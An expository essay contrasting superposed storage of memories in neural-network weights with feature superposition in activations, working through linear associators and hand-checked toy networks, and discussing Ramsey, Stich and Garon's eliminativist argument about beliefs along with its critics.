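# Superposed storage in weights and superposition of features in activations

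## Weights, activations and two meanings of superposition

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network responds suitably to its inputs. The word *superposition* has two meanings in writing about these networks. The connectionists of the 1980s, who used the networks to model memory, perception and language, meant that many memories are stored in the same weights. Since 2022, researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have used the word to mean that the activity of a layer of units represents more properties of the input than the layer has units.

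In both senses of superposition, many things share one set of resources. Because the two claims share a name, evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. But weights stay the same from one input to the next, while activations change, so a finding about activations may not show how the weights store what a network has learned. This matters to anyone who hopes to find or delete a single item of a network's knowledge.

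### A network with six weights

A network small enough to work out by hand shows the difference. It has five units in three layers: two input units, a hidden layer of two units, and one output unit. Each input unit connects to both hidden units, and each hidden unit connects to the output, which makes six weights. The value that a unit takes on a particular input is its activation, and the activations of a layer, in order, form a vector. A hidden unit multiplies each input activation by the weight on the connection from it and adds up the results; the output unit does the same with the hidden activations. (Larger networks usually add a constant to each sum, the unit's bias, and pass the total through a further function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. This example does without both.)

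Let the first hidden unit receive the two inputs with weights 2 and 1, and the second with weights 1 and 3. Let the output unit receive the two hidden units with weights 1 and 2. Two inputs, A and B, then give these results:

| Input | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 |
| B = (0, 1) | (1, 3) | 1×1 + 2×3 = 7 |

When B replaces A, the hidden vector (2, 1) disappears and no unit keeps a copy. The six weights don't change, and a saved copy of the network is a list of those weights. So while the network processes B, its disposition to answer 4 to A is stored only in the weights. Both answers also depend on both output weights. Raising the first output weight from 1 to 2 changes the answer to A from 4 to 6 and the answer to B from 7 to 8.

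### Patterns over units, memories over connections

The classic statement of both kinds of sharing is *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). For activations, it contrasts the simplest scheme, which uses one unit for each entity, with a scheme in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities.

Their account of memory concerns weights. To store an item, the network changes its connections so that the item's pattern becomes stable, and a fragment of the pattern, such as a partial description, will then set off activity that fills in the rest. They write that patterns that are not active "do not exist anywhere", but the network can re-create them because its connection strengths have changed. Each connection strength helps to store many patterns, so no particular memory has a single location.

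Hinton and colleagues give a statistical argument for why a new memory need not do much damage to old ones. If storing an item changes a very large number of weights, each very slightly and always in the direction that helps the new pattern, the small changes add up to a large effect for that pattern. For an unrelated pattern, some of the changes help and others hinder, so they mostly cancel. The remainder is interference, the unwanted effect of one stored item on the reading of another. Using patterns at right angles to one another would remove interference entirely, but it would also remove the generalization that the same spillover produces.

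Their example is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning this changes the weights on connections from the units active for *chimpanzee*. Many of these units are also active for *gorilla*, so the network becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions too. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike them, further weight changes remove the link between onions and the part of the pattern that all apes share, leaving onions linked only to the part that distinguishes chimpanzees. The authors state that this works if the patterns for the apes contain such a shared part.

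Superposed storage also makes remembering hard to distinguish from reconstructing. A genuine memory is a pattern that is stable because the network changed its weights when the event occurred, whereas a confabulation is stable because of changes the network made while storing several other patterns. The two may look the same from within the system.

The chapter's mathematics concerns activations. Suppose that units record the position of a point in a space of *k* dimensions, and that each unit switches on when the point falls within a zone of radius *r* around the unit's centre. As the point moves along a line, the code changes each time the point crosses the edge of a zone, so accuracy depends on how many zones the line cuts. The centres of those zones lie within *r* of the line, in a cylinder whose cross-section grows as *r*^(*k*−1). With *n* units, accuracy is therefore proportional to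 *n* × *r*^(*k*−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, although each unit on its own locates the point less precisely. Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding, and they note that it requires sparse features, because when many points are present together, each zone contains several of them and the pattern of active units no longer distinguishes one combination from another.

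### Van Gelder's definition

The 1986 chapter defined distributed representation by patterns of activity alone. Van Gelder, in *Philosophy and Connectionist Theory* (1991), found this definition too narrow even for connectionist purposes, since networks contain at least two kinds of distributed representation: patterns of activity, and the patterns of connectivity that turn one activity pattern into another. He also thought the definition was too broad. Taken literally, it includes a pocket calculator, which encodes a number as a string of bits in a register, with each bit helping to represent many numbers over the course of a calculation.

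His remedy was the concept of superposition. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, he counted two contents as superposed if the same resources represent both. He gave two examples: different items represented as patterns of activity over one set of units, and "multiple different associations encoded in one set of weights". He intended the definition to cover both activations and weights.

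The definition doesn't capture one difference between the two examples. The hidden layer of the six-weight network carries (2, 1) or (1, 3) but never both at once, so A and B use the same units at different times, like numbers in the calculator's register. The weights, however, hold the answers to both A and B all the time. Van Gelder's dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), has a stricter wording, which requires a single point in the space of representations to stand for many contents simultaneously. Weights easily meet this requirement, and van Gelder's encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation* describes it as standard for one set of weights in a feedforward network to represent many associations between input and output. Activity patterns meet it only if one vector carries several things at once, as coarse coding allows for a few sparse features.

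Van Gelder also held that superposition comes in degrees. Some contents may use all of the resources and others only part of them, and a given resource may serve few contents or many. The measure depends on what one counts as a unit of resource. Experiments with trained networks support him. LibreTexts reports that Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network on a logic problem, worked out how local the role of each of its 16 hidden units was, and then removed the units one at a time. Removing a unit with a more local role caused a deeper and more specific deficit. One network can therefore contain both units with fairly local roles and units that serve many purposes, so we can infer little about any particular item from the fact that a network is called "distributed".

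The textbook also raises the objection that older symbolic models of the mind describe concepts as sets of features, and one feature, such as *has wings*, can belong to many concepts. If that counts as superposition, then superposition does not distinguish connectionism from those models. The objection has force against the sharing of features and units, but much less against the sharing of weights, because a traditional semantic network gives each concept its own node and records a new fact on that concept's links. If such a network is taught that chimpanzees like onions, for example, the gorilla node does not change until some further process extends the fact to gorillas.

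### Clark on what shows during learning

Andy Clark made nearly this point in *Superpositional connectionism* (1993), a reply to a critique of connectionism by Marinov. Connectionists had often promoted their "subsymbolic" codes, which break a concept such as *coffee* into many fine-grained features. Clark concedes that these codes don't set networks apart, because classical systems can use fine-grained features too. Some classical systems, such as the decision-tree program ID3, also learn from the statistics of examples, as networks do. On a fixed task, the two kinds of system may be hard to tell apart.

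Clark sees superposed storage as the distinguishing feature of connectionism. To see its effects, one has to look beyond the finished task to how the system learns, how it trains on several tasks together, and how it later trains on new ones. A system that keeps each fact in a separate record can add one without changing the others, but a network with shared weights has to fit new material into weights that already store the old. Learning the new material may therefore improve performance on the old through generalization, or worsen it.

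At its worst, the damage is catastrophic interference, the abrupt loss of earlier learning. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) describes a design by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto that avoids it. They combined three separate networks with a gating network that selects which of the three responds, and trained the whole system to report either a letter's identity or its location. During training, one network came to handle location and another identity, though nobody had assigned these tasks in advance. When the tasks use different weights, training on one doesn't overwrite what was learned for the other, as Clark's account would predict. The experiment also shows that learning by adjusting weights does not always lead to all tasks sharing the same weights.

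Clark's usage is less precise in his book *Associative Engines*, where superpositional storage is the first of three features he admires in connectionist models. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich (1994) explains the idea as many units and weights playing a role in recognizing many different patterns, which does not distinguish the two kinds of resource. He complains that Clark never says what he means by "representation", and that much of the book suggests that the representations are activations of the hidden units. If so, "superpositional" describes both storage in the weights and representation in the activations.

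### The modern claim

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* states the modern claim that networks represent, at least approximately linearly, more features than their activation space has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that corresponds to a direction in that space. Because there are more of these directions than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles to one another, so features interfere. A 2022 toy model made it possible to study this interference.

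That claim comes from the activation half of the 1986 chapter. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, relates the new work to the old phrase "distributed representation" and argues that the phrase covers two different strategies. A network representing coloured shapes may have one neuron for green and another for square, and represent a green square by activating both, which Olah calls composition. Or it may give each coloured shape an arbitrary pattern over a handful of neurons, as four bits can label sixteen objects. This is superposition at its maximum, and it leaves no room for composition. The two strategies compete for the same space of possible patterns, but a network can mix them if only a few features are present at once. Hinton and colleagues had set the same condition on coarse coding.

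Olah compares only codes in the activity of neurons. His comparison does not cover the other half of the 1986 chapter, in which each connection helps to store many patterns.

### Three claims about weights

The claim that a network superposes its memories in its weights may mean any of three things. The weakest is sharing, which means that each weight contributes to many stored items. A stronger claim is that the items are not separable, so the weights cannot be split into parts that each carry one item and can be removed alone. The strongest is that no adjustment to the weights can change one item without changing others.

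Each stronger claim implies the milder ones. If the items were separable, removing one part would change one item and leave the rest unchanged, so if no item can change alone, the items are not separable. Items with no weights in common would be separable, so inseparable items must share weights. The milder claims do not imply the stronger ones. In the six-weight network, the answers to A and B share both output weights, and changing either weight alone changes both answers. But one answer can still change alone if both weights move in the right proportion. Raising the first output weight from 1 to 4 and lowering the second from 2 to 1 changes the answer to A from 4 to 9 and leaves the answer to B at 7.

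If the same network is given a third input, C = (1, 1), its answer is 11, the sum of its answers to A and B. This holds whatever the six weights are, so nobody can change one of the three answers without changing at least one of the others. The strongest claim is therefore true of the network with three items, though it was false with two. A defender of separability may reply that the answer to C is not a third memory, only a consequence of the two real ones. That is a fair reply, but it assumes we can tell what a network has stored from what merely follows, a distinction that Hinton and colleagues found blurred.

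Items might be inseparable even if each one can be changed on its own. For each item, a search might find an adjustment that alters it and spares the others, but these adjustments might not divide the weights among the items. After a change to B, the adjustment for A might have to be worked out again. Successfully editing a single item therefore refutes the claim that no item can change alone, but it does not show that the items are separable.

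Weight-level holism, the middle claim, is that the stored items are not separable. The 1986 chapter directly supports sharing but does not establish holism. Sharing implies that nobody can point to the place where a memory is stored, but a memory could still consist of a small contribution to every connection and be removed without disturbing the others. The correction about apes and onions even suggests that selective change is possible. The difference between sharing and holism matters when philosophers draw conclusions from superposed storage, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon did about belief.

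Holism also has a counterpart in the philosophy of science. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) study how biologists explain a system by identifying its components and assigning each a function, and they warn that this does not always work. Weight-level holism does not quite fit their category of integrated systems, whose components are linked by feedback. Bechtel explains that these components still carry out specific tasks, though in close interaction. The macaque visual system, for example, has 32 regions with roughly 300 sets of connections among them, and researchers still credit different regions with different work. According to weight-level holism, the weights do not divide among stored items in a comparable way. The view is closer to another of the book's categories, systems that do not appear decomposable, where researchers appeal to interactions between simple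 components without assigning each one a function.

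## Several memories in one weight matrix: the linear associator

The linear associator is a memory made from a single layer of connections. It is small enough to check by hand, and it shows that items can share every weight and still be separable.

### Associative memories around 1970

Around 1970 several researchers wanted a memory that spreads its items over the same elements, as a hologram spreads an image over a whole photographic plate. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, argued that other devices could improve on the hologram as a model of associative memory. Their device, the associative net, has a switch wherever an input line crosses an output line. To store a pair of patterns, the net turns on every switch where an active input line meets an active output line.

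Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, defined a local store as one in which each location contributes to one message only, and a distributed store as one in which a location may contribute to several. He recognized that sharing locations risks interference.

Two 1972 papers used graded weights instead of switches. In Anderson (1972), *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, each weight changes by an amount proportional to the product of the activities at its two ends, so the change requires no information from elsewhere in the network. The changes for different items add up. Anderson called this an interactive memory because the items interact in storage, and calculated how much noise they add to one another's recall. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, gave the same scheme in the matrix form that follows.

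### Three items in eight weights

Each item pairs a key, the input vector that serves as the cue, with a value, the output vector that the memory should return. The outer product of a value *v* and a key *k*, written *vk*ᵀ, is a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th number in *v* times the *j*th number in *k*. The memory is the sum of these matrices:

*M* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + *v*₃*k*₃ᵀ

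To recall an item, one multiplies *M* by its key. Here are three items for a network with four input units and two output units:

| Item | Key | Value | Contribution to row 1 of *M* | Contribution to row 2 of *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½(1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | ½(1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | ½(1, 1, −1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
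| Sum | | | (0.5, −0.5, 1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0.5) |

Each of the three items raises or lowers every one of the eight weights by 0.5, yet recall is exact. For the second key, the first output is ½(0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.5) = 1 and the second is ½(0.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5) = −1, which together match the stored value (1, −1).

This happens because recall with *k*₂ returns each stored value multiplied by the overlap of its key with *k*₂. The overlap of two keys is their dot product, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The overlap of *k*₂ with itself is 1 and with the other two keys is 0, so only *v*₂ comes back. Kohonen proved that recall is perfect whenever all the keys are at right angles.

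Subtracting *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ deletes item 2. This changes every weight by 0.5 and leaves the rows (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The second key now returns (0, 0), while the first and third still return (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The stored items are therefore separable, although none had a weight to itself. Four of the weights are now zero because the contributions of items 1 and 3 cancel there.

The sharing does not depend on feature superposition either. The three keys are at right angles in a four-dimensional space, so the input layer has one dimension to spare. The output layer has only two units, so its three values cannot all be at right angles, but they can be if each key serves as its own value, as in Kohonen's auto-associative memory. Each layer then has three directions in four dimensions, and each weight in the four-by-four matrix *M* is still a sum of three contributions, now each +0.25 or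 −0.25.

Kohonen also showed that recall depends little on any particular weight. For a single stored pattern with a key of ones and minus ones, about 100 randomly chosen weights per output unit keep the relative error of recall near 10 percent, however long the key is. In a simulation with 140 input elements, he superimposed two patterns on 4,000 randomly placed connections, about a fifth of the number in a full matrix. When given partial versions of the patterns, the network recalled the stored patterns, but with some portions missing.

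Whether stored items can be separated depends on how the memory combines them as well as on whether they share weights. Each switch in the associative net is either on or off, so a switch that two pairs need is in the same state as one that only one pair needs. The key and value of an unwanted pair therefore do not reveal which of its switches other pairs also use. A memory that sums graded weights avoids this loss, because a pair's contribution can be subtracted from the total. A 1970 review reprinted in Willshaw's thesis suggests that the net works best with modest sharing, when about half the switches are on and most are either off or turned on by only one association.

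### Many ways to split one matrix

Deleting item 2 required knowing its key, because the eight weights do not determine which items went into them. An outer product is a rank-one matrix (its rows are all multiples of a single row), and there are infinitely many ways to write *M* as a sum of rank-one matrices. In the example, *v*₃ is the negative of *v*₂, so the contributions of items 2 and 3 combine into one outer product. A memory containing only the original item 1 and a second item with key (0, −0.71, 0.71, 0) and value (1.41, −1.41) has the same weights, apart from rounding.

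*M* can also be split so that the items share no weights. The key (1, 0, 0, 0) takes the first column of *M*, (0.5, 0.5), as its value, and the keys (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) take the other three columns in order. These four outer products also add up to *M*, and each key recalls its value exactly. Each weight now contributes to only one item, which makes *M* a local store by Willshaw's definition.

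Whether the weights of *M* are shared therefore depends on the keys the memory receives as well as on its eight numbers. A person who set up the memory has a list of the keys, but in a trained network the keys are activation vectors arriving at the layer, and an investigator has to discover which ones matter.

The values are easier to obtain. If *k*₂ is at right angles to the other keys, multiplying *M* by *k*₂ gives *v*₂, and one can then subtract *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ from *M*. If *k*₂ overlaps with other keys, the product also includes parts of their values, so this method subtracts the wrong matrix.

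### A fourth key that overlaps the first

Let the fourth key be (0.683, −0.183, −0.183, 0.683), with value (2, 0). Its length is 1, its overlap with the first key is 0.5, and its overlap with the other two is 0. Adding *v*₄*k*₄ᵀ to *M* has these effects on recall:

| Key | Stored value | Recalled value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (2, 1) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
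| 4 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (2.5, 0.5) |

Keys 1 and 4 each return their own value plus half of the other's. Kohonen called this effect crosstalk. If the fourth value had also been (1, 1), both keys would have returned (1.5, 1.5), and the overlap would have strengthened the right answer. Before the fourth value was stored, *M* already returned (0.5, 0.5) for the fourth key, which is half the value stored for the similar first key. Hinton and colleagues described this spillover, which here is a single term in the sum. It counts as generalization if similar keys should have similar values, and as interference if not.

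When keys overlap, deleting an item cleanly requires knowing more than its key. Subtracting the outer product of *k*₄ and *v*₄ restores the old matrix exactly, but someone who knows only *k*₄ would read its value from the matrix as (2.5, 0.5) and subtract too much. The fourth key would then return (0, 0), as intended, but the first key would return (0.75, 0.75) instead of (1, 1).

### McClelland and Rumelhart's distributed memory

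McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, built a psychological model on these ideas. Psychologists disagreed about whether people who see many examples of a category remember an average of them (the prototype) or the separate examples. The model offered a third possibility, in which a single set of weights behaves in some respects like a store of prototypes and in others like a store of examples.

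Its basic part is a module in which each unit connects to every other unit but not to itself. A unit has an activation between −1 and 1. It receives external input from outside the module and internal input, which is a weighted sum of the other units' activations. Positive total input pushes the activation towards 1, negative total input pushes it towards −1, and decay pulls it back towards 0. The simulations let the units interact for 50 cycles, by which time the pattern has settled, and then adjust the weights.

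The adjustment follows the delta rule. For each unit *i*, the rule takes the difference between external and internal input, Δ*ᵢ*, and changes the weight from unit *j* to unit *i* by *S* × Δ*ᵢ* × *aⱼ*, where *aⱼ* is the activation of unit *j* and *S* sets the step size. The change is again proportional to a product of two quantities, but the error Δ*ᵢ* replaces the value. A unit's incoming weights stop changing once the other units correctly predict its external input.

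The same rule repairs the interference in the four-item example. The original *M* returns (0.5, 0.5) for the fourth item instead of (2, 0), so the error is (1.5, −0.5). With *S* set to 1, adding the outer product of this error and the key corrects item 4 but moves item 1 from (1, 1) to (1.75, 0.75). Presenting item 1 next corrects it but moves item 4 to (1.625, 0.125), leaving a quarter of its original error. Each further round reduces the error to a quarter of its previous size, and in the limit all four keys return their exact values.

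The corrected matrix is still separable, but the part to subtract for item 1 is no longer *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ. It now combines *v*₁ with a vector at right angles to the other three keys, so finding it requires knowing all the keys. With five keys in four dimensions, at least one key would be a combination of the others, so its answer would follow from theirs, as the answer to C did in the six-weight network. A later section covers modern capacity results, which concern how many facts a matrix can hold when the demands on recall are less strict.

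### Dogs, cats and bagels

McClelland and Rumelhart's first demonstration used a module of eight units and two orthogonal patterns. The module learned one pattern over ten presentations, then the other over ten more. The final weights were the sum of the weights for the two patterns, and learning the second left the response to the first unchanged.

They then tested correlated patterns in a module of 24 units, 8 for a name and 16 for a visual appearance. The three categories were dog, cat and bagel. The dog and cat prototypes had a correlation of 0.5, the same as keys 1 and 4 above, while the bagel was uncorrelated with both. They trained the module only on distorted patterns, 50 for each prototype, made by flipping each element's sign with probability 0.1. After training, each name retrieved the right visual prototype and vice versa, with every sign correct. The dog and cat patterns had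 caused more trouble early in training, and a fragment common to both animals still produced a blend.

The signs of the weights matched the correlations between units, but their sizes also depended on how many other units helped to predict the same activation, because each connection can be weaker when more units contribute. One can therefore learn little about any one category from a single weight, even when the experimenters chose the stored items themselves.

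Interference produces the prototype. In another simulation, the module was trained on 50 dogs, each with its own name and a visual pattern made by flipping each element of the prototype with probability 0.2. The product of two visual units' values has the same sign as in the prototype if neither element flips or both do, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Under the simple product rule, about 34 of the 50 dogs would push the weight between those units in the prototype's direction and 16 in the other, so the average remains and much of the individual variation cancels. The module responded more strongly to the prototype than to any distortion of it, though it had not learned to connect the prototype with any of the names.

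The module can also retain individual examples. When two particular dogs, Rover and Fido, recurred among the varied dogs in the park, the module learned both along with the general pattern and retrieved the right name for each. Rover's appearance differed from the prototype in only one of 16 elements, but the delta rule gave that element strong connections to the name units that distinguish *Rover* from *dog*.

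Whether the model's response improves more for the prototype or for the training examples depends on the training set. McClelland and Rumelhart simulated a series of experiments by Whittlesea, in which people copied letter strings and later tried to identify briefly flashed ones. With five training strings that each differed from the prototype in two letters, the model's response improved by 0.29 for the training strings and by 0.24 for the prototype. With five strings that each differed in only one letter, a condition Whittlesea had not run, it improved by 0.24 for the training strings and by 0.28 for the prototype. Wherever Whittlesea found a difference within an experiment, the simulation produced one in the same direction. This supports the model against pure prototype theories, but McClelland and Rumelhart conceded that in most of their simulations it makes the same predictions as models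 that store each experience separately.

The linear associator makes that concession easy to understand. Suppose a memory stores its three keys and values as a list. Given a cue, it multiplies each value by the overlap between its key and the cue, then adds up the results. It will return exactly what *M* returns for every cue. The list contains 18 numbers and keeps the three items separate, whereas *M* combines them in eight numbers.

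McClelland and Rumelhart wrote that convincing evidence of separate storage would refute their model, and suggested that an experiment might provide it by separating the effects of different memory experiences. But subtracting *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ from *M* removes only one item's effect, even though all three items were stored in the same eight weights. An experiment that isolated the effect of one memory would therefore count against weight-level holism about that memory system, but it would not show that the memory had its own weights.

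## Sixteen propositions in one small network: Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument

The items in the linear associator share every weight, but one can still remove them individually. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that the propositions stored in a trained network with a hidden layer do not exist separately in this way. They concluded that if human memory works like that network, there are no beliefs, at least as people ordinarily conceive of them.

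Philosophers call the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want *folk psychology*. Eliminativism about beliefs is the view that beliefs do not exist. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, Stich had already told Paul Smolensky, a leading theorist of connectionism, that if his kind of model succeeded, the consequences for folk psychology would be radical. The 1990 paper gave a worked example.

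### Networks A and B

Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there are 64 + 4 = 68 weights. Each hidden and output unit also has a bias, for a total of 73 parameters. Eight inputs encode the subject of a sentence and eight encode the property. *Dogs have fur*, for instance, is encoded as 11000011 00001111. An output near 1 means "true" and an output near 0 means "false".

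The training set contained ten true propositions and six false ones. A dash marks a combination that Ramsey and colleagues left out:

| | fur | paws | fleas | legs | scales | fins | gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats | true | true | true | – | – | false | false |
| Fish | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

They trained the network by back-propagation, which adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the error in the output. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly classified two propositions that were not in the training set, *Cats have legs* as true and *Cats have scales* as false. Network B had the same layout and was trained the same way, but its training set included one more proposition, *Fish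 have eggs*.

No network without a hidden layer could learn this table. If the inputs connected straight to the output, the totals for *Dogs have fleas* and *Fish have scales* would have the same sum as those for *Dogs have scales* and *Fish have fleas*, because both pairs switch on the same input units. But the first pair is true and the second false, so the first would need the higher sum. Network A's output therefore can't be a plain sum of separate contributions, as the linear associator's is.

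### From the network to the denial of belief

Ramsey and colleagues begin by attributing to folk psychology a view they call propositional modularity, on which beliefs and similar states are functionally discrete, have meanings, and cause other such states and behaviour. If beliefs are functionally discrete, a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

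A person can also draw a conclusion from one belief without using another that supports the same conclusion. Inspector Clouseau believes that a butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could infer from either of these beliefs that the butler is lying, and on the common-sense view there is usually a fact about which one he used.

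Older models of memory fit this picture. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves, so a programmer can delete one proposition without affecting the others and can see whether a given search reached it. Ramsey and colleagues find no such separate storage in Network A, where every answer depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, and each of these contributes to the answers for many propositions. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer. If human memory works like this, nothing in it fits the common-sense description of a belief.

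Ramsey, Stich and Garon compare Network A with Network B, which stores one additional proposition, *Fish have eggs*. In a semantic network, one could point to the node added for that proposition. Networks A and B differ in many places, and according to Ramsey and colleagues, none of these differences is the belief that fish have eggs. They add that the many possible networks that store *Dogs have fur* share no feature that connectionist theory could both describe and use in a law. Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural kind about which one can state laws, but in connectionist psychology they would be a miscellaneous collection.

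Those of these networks that have the layout of Network A do all meet one condition on their 73 parameters, which is that the input 11000011 00001111 produces an output above 0.9. But this condition only restates what the networks do, and a law of psychology would need a more informative common property.

Folk psychology could be wrong about beliefs even if beliefs exist. Copernicus rejected Ptolemy's account of the planets without concluding that planets don't exist, whereas phlogiston was rejected along with its theory. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule that separates the two kinds of case. They think one has to judge how different the new theory's entities are from the old theory's, and they judge the states of Network A to be very different from beliefs.

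Their thesis is conditional, and they take no position on whether human memory works like Network A. It covers only networks that store information in a widely distributed way, whose hidden units don't work as symbols, and whose builders offer them as theories of cognition rather than of the underlying neural machinery. Some critics doubted that such networks could hold hundreds of thousands of propositions, or pick up a fact from one hearing as Henry can. Ramsey and colleagues reply that if no network of this kind can model human memory, the "if" part of their thesis is false and the thesis is true by default.

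Ramsey, Stich and Garon use "widely distributed" to mean that the representations of particular propositions cannot be isolated in the units, weights and biases. Their definition therefore already includes weight-level holism, and the claim that Network A satisfies it needs evidence.

### Three proposals for finding separate beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues consider three ways in which Network A might contain discrete beliefs after all. One is that its weights hold a discrete code that nobody has noticed. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, making the sentence hard to locate, but someone who knew the system well enough could still erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a network might contain such a code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they insist that the critic has to show that such a code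 is likely to exist.

That may be a fair rule for a debate, but inseparability is still an assumption under it. Inspecting the weights cannot establish inseparability, because separate items are not visible in the linear associator's weights either.

Another proposal identifies each belief with a point in the space of possible hidden-layer activations. When Network A receives *Dogs have fur*, its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), presumably percentages of full activation, and these are the coordinates of that belief's point. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last and that people hold a great many at once. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they had probably not thought of it today. A hidden pattern, however, exists only while the network processes the matching input, and the network has at most one pattern at any moment.

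This reply limits what any analysis of activations can show about stored belief. Even if a method such as a sparse autoencoder split every hidden pattern into meaningful parts, those parts would vanish with the input, just as the whole pattern does. The analysis would show what the network represents at that moment, but everything else it has learned would still be in the weights, whether stored separately or not. Success or failure in decomposing activations therefore does not settle whether the weights store beliefs separately or holistically.

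Activations may still be relevant to the other half of propositional modularity, the difference between a belief in use and an idle one. A network has only one pattern at a time, but that pattern can represent several things at once, as in coarse coding. If Clouseau's hidden pattern had a part for the train and none for the hotel, that would be some evidence about which belief he used. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that lasting beliefs and active ones don't need the same explanation. The connection strengths and the history of learning may account for lasting beliefs, and hidden patterns for active ones. She notes that symbolic theories make a similar division. A mind can't store a separate sentence for everything a person believes, so these theories treat many beliefs as dispositions.

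The remaining proposal also relies on dispositions. It holds that to believe that dogs have fur is to be disposed to produce the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) when the question comes up. A disposition lasts, as a sugar cube stays soluble when no water is near. But Ramsey and colleagues deny that a network's dispositions are discrete causes. They see no way to say whether its disposition to respond to one proposition played a role when it responded to another. Network A is a poor test of this because it judges each sentence in a single pass, without reasoning from one proposition to another as Clouseau does.

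### Idle memories in shared weights

Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), trace the argument to the single idea that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, so are all the other representations they encode. They offer a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though that representation is spread out.

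The linear associator is a counterexample too. When it receives the first key, all eight weights take part in recall, but item 2 doesn't affect the answer because its key does not overlap the first. Item 4 does affect the answer once it is stored. Given the list of keys, we can calculate exactly how much each stored item affected an answer.

Item 2 is spread over all eight weights, and one can still remove it alone. It is hard to see what more "distributed" or "discrete" could require. A defender of the 1990 argument may still say that no part is really both, because item 2 is separate only in the analyst's equation and the memory itself contains eight sums. A better defence is that Network A is not linear. Its hidden units don't respond in proportion to their totals, so the effect of changing one weight depends on the others, and nobody has shown that its propositions make contributions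 that one could subtract.

Egan accepts that distributed networks lack discrete parts for individual propositions, but disputes what Ramsey and colleagues infer from this. They assume that a representation must be a discrete part of the network to cause anything, and she finds no argument for this in their paper. In genetics, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia is a discrete cause of the disease. The chemical structure that makes it up may have no special significance in biochemistry, yet nobody concludes that the gene causes nothing. Beliefs might likewise be discrete causes in folk psychology without being discrete structures in the network. If Egan is right, beliefs could exist even if storage in the weights is holistic.

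Clark tried to identify which belief caused an action without looking for the belief in the weights. As Stich describes Clark's test in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without believing that cats have fur.

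Stich replies with an example in which Clouseau reached his conclusion from the belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so by Clark's test the belief about the train was not a cause. Stich adds that people often have several beliefs that would lead to the same conclusion. The objection is sound, but it applies to counterfactual accounts of causation in general and has little to do with networks.

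Applying the test to a network raises a further difficulty, because one has to specify what the network would have been like without the belief. One could train a new network without it, as with Network A, which lacks the proposition about fish eggs, but the new network may differ in other ways too. Or one could remove the belief from the existing weights, but only if it is removable. Clark's test therefore does not avoid the question of how the weights store beliefs.

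### What common sense is committed to

Whether a discovery about memory could count against the existence of beliefs depends on what folk psychology claims. Egan defends what she calls a minimalist reading, on which beliefs are internal states that have meanings and cause behaviour, and folk psychology includes no account of how they do so. She draws partly on developmental psychology. By the age of six or seven, children can competently explain other people's actions in terms of beliefs and desires, and there is no sign that they think causes have to be discrete structures in the head. Folk psychology could still be false on this reading. It would be false of a robot whose every movement Martians controlled remotely, because the robot's internal states would not cause its behaviour.

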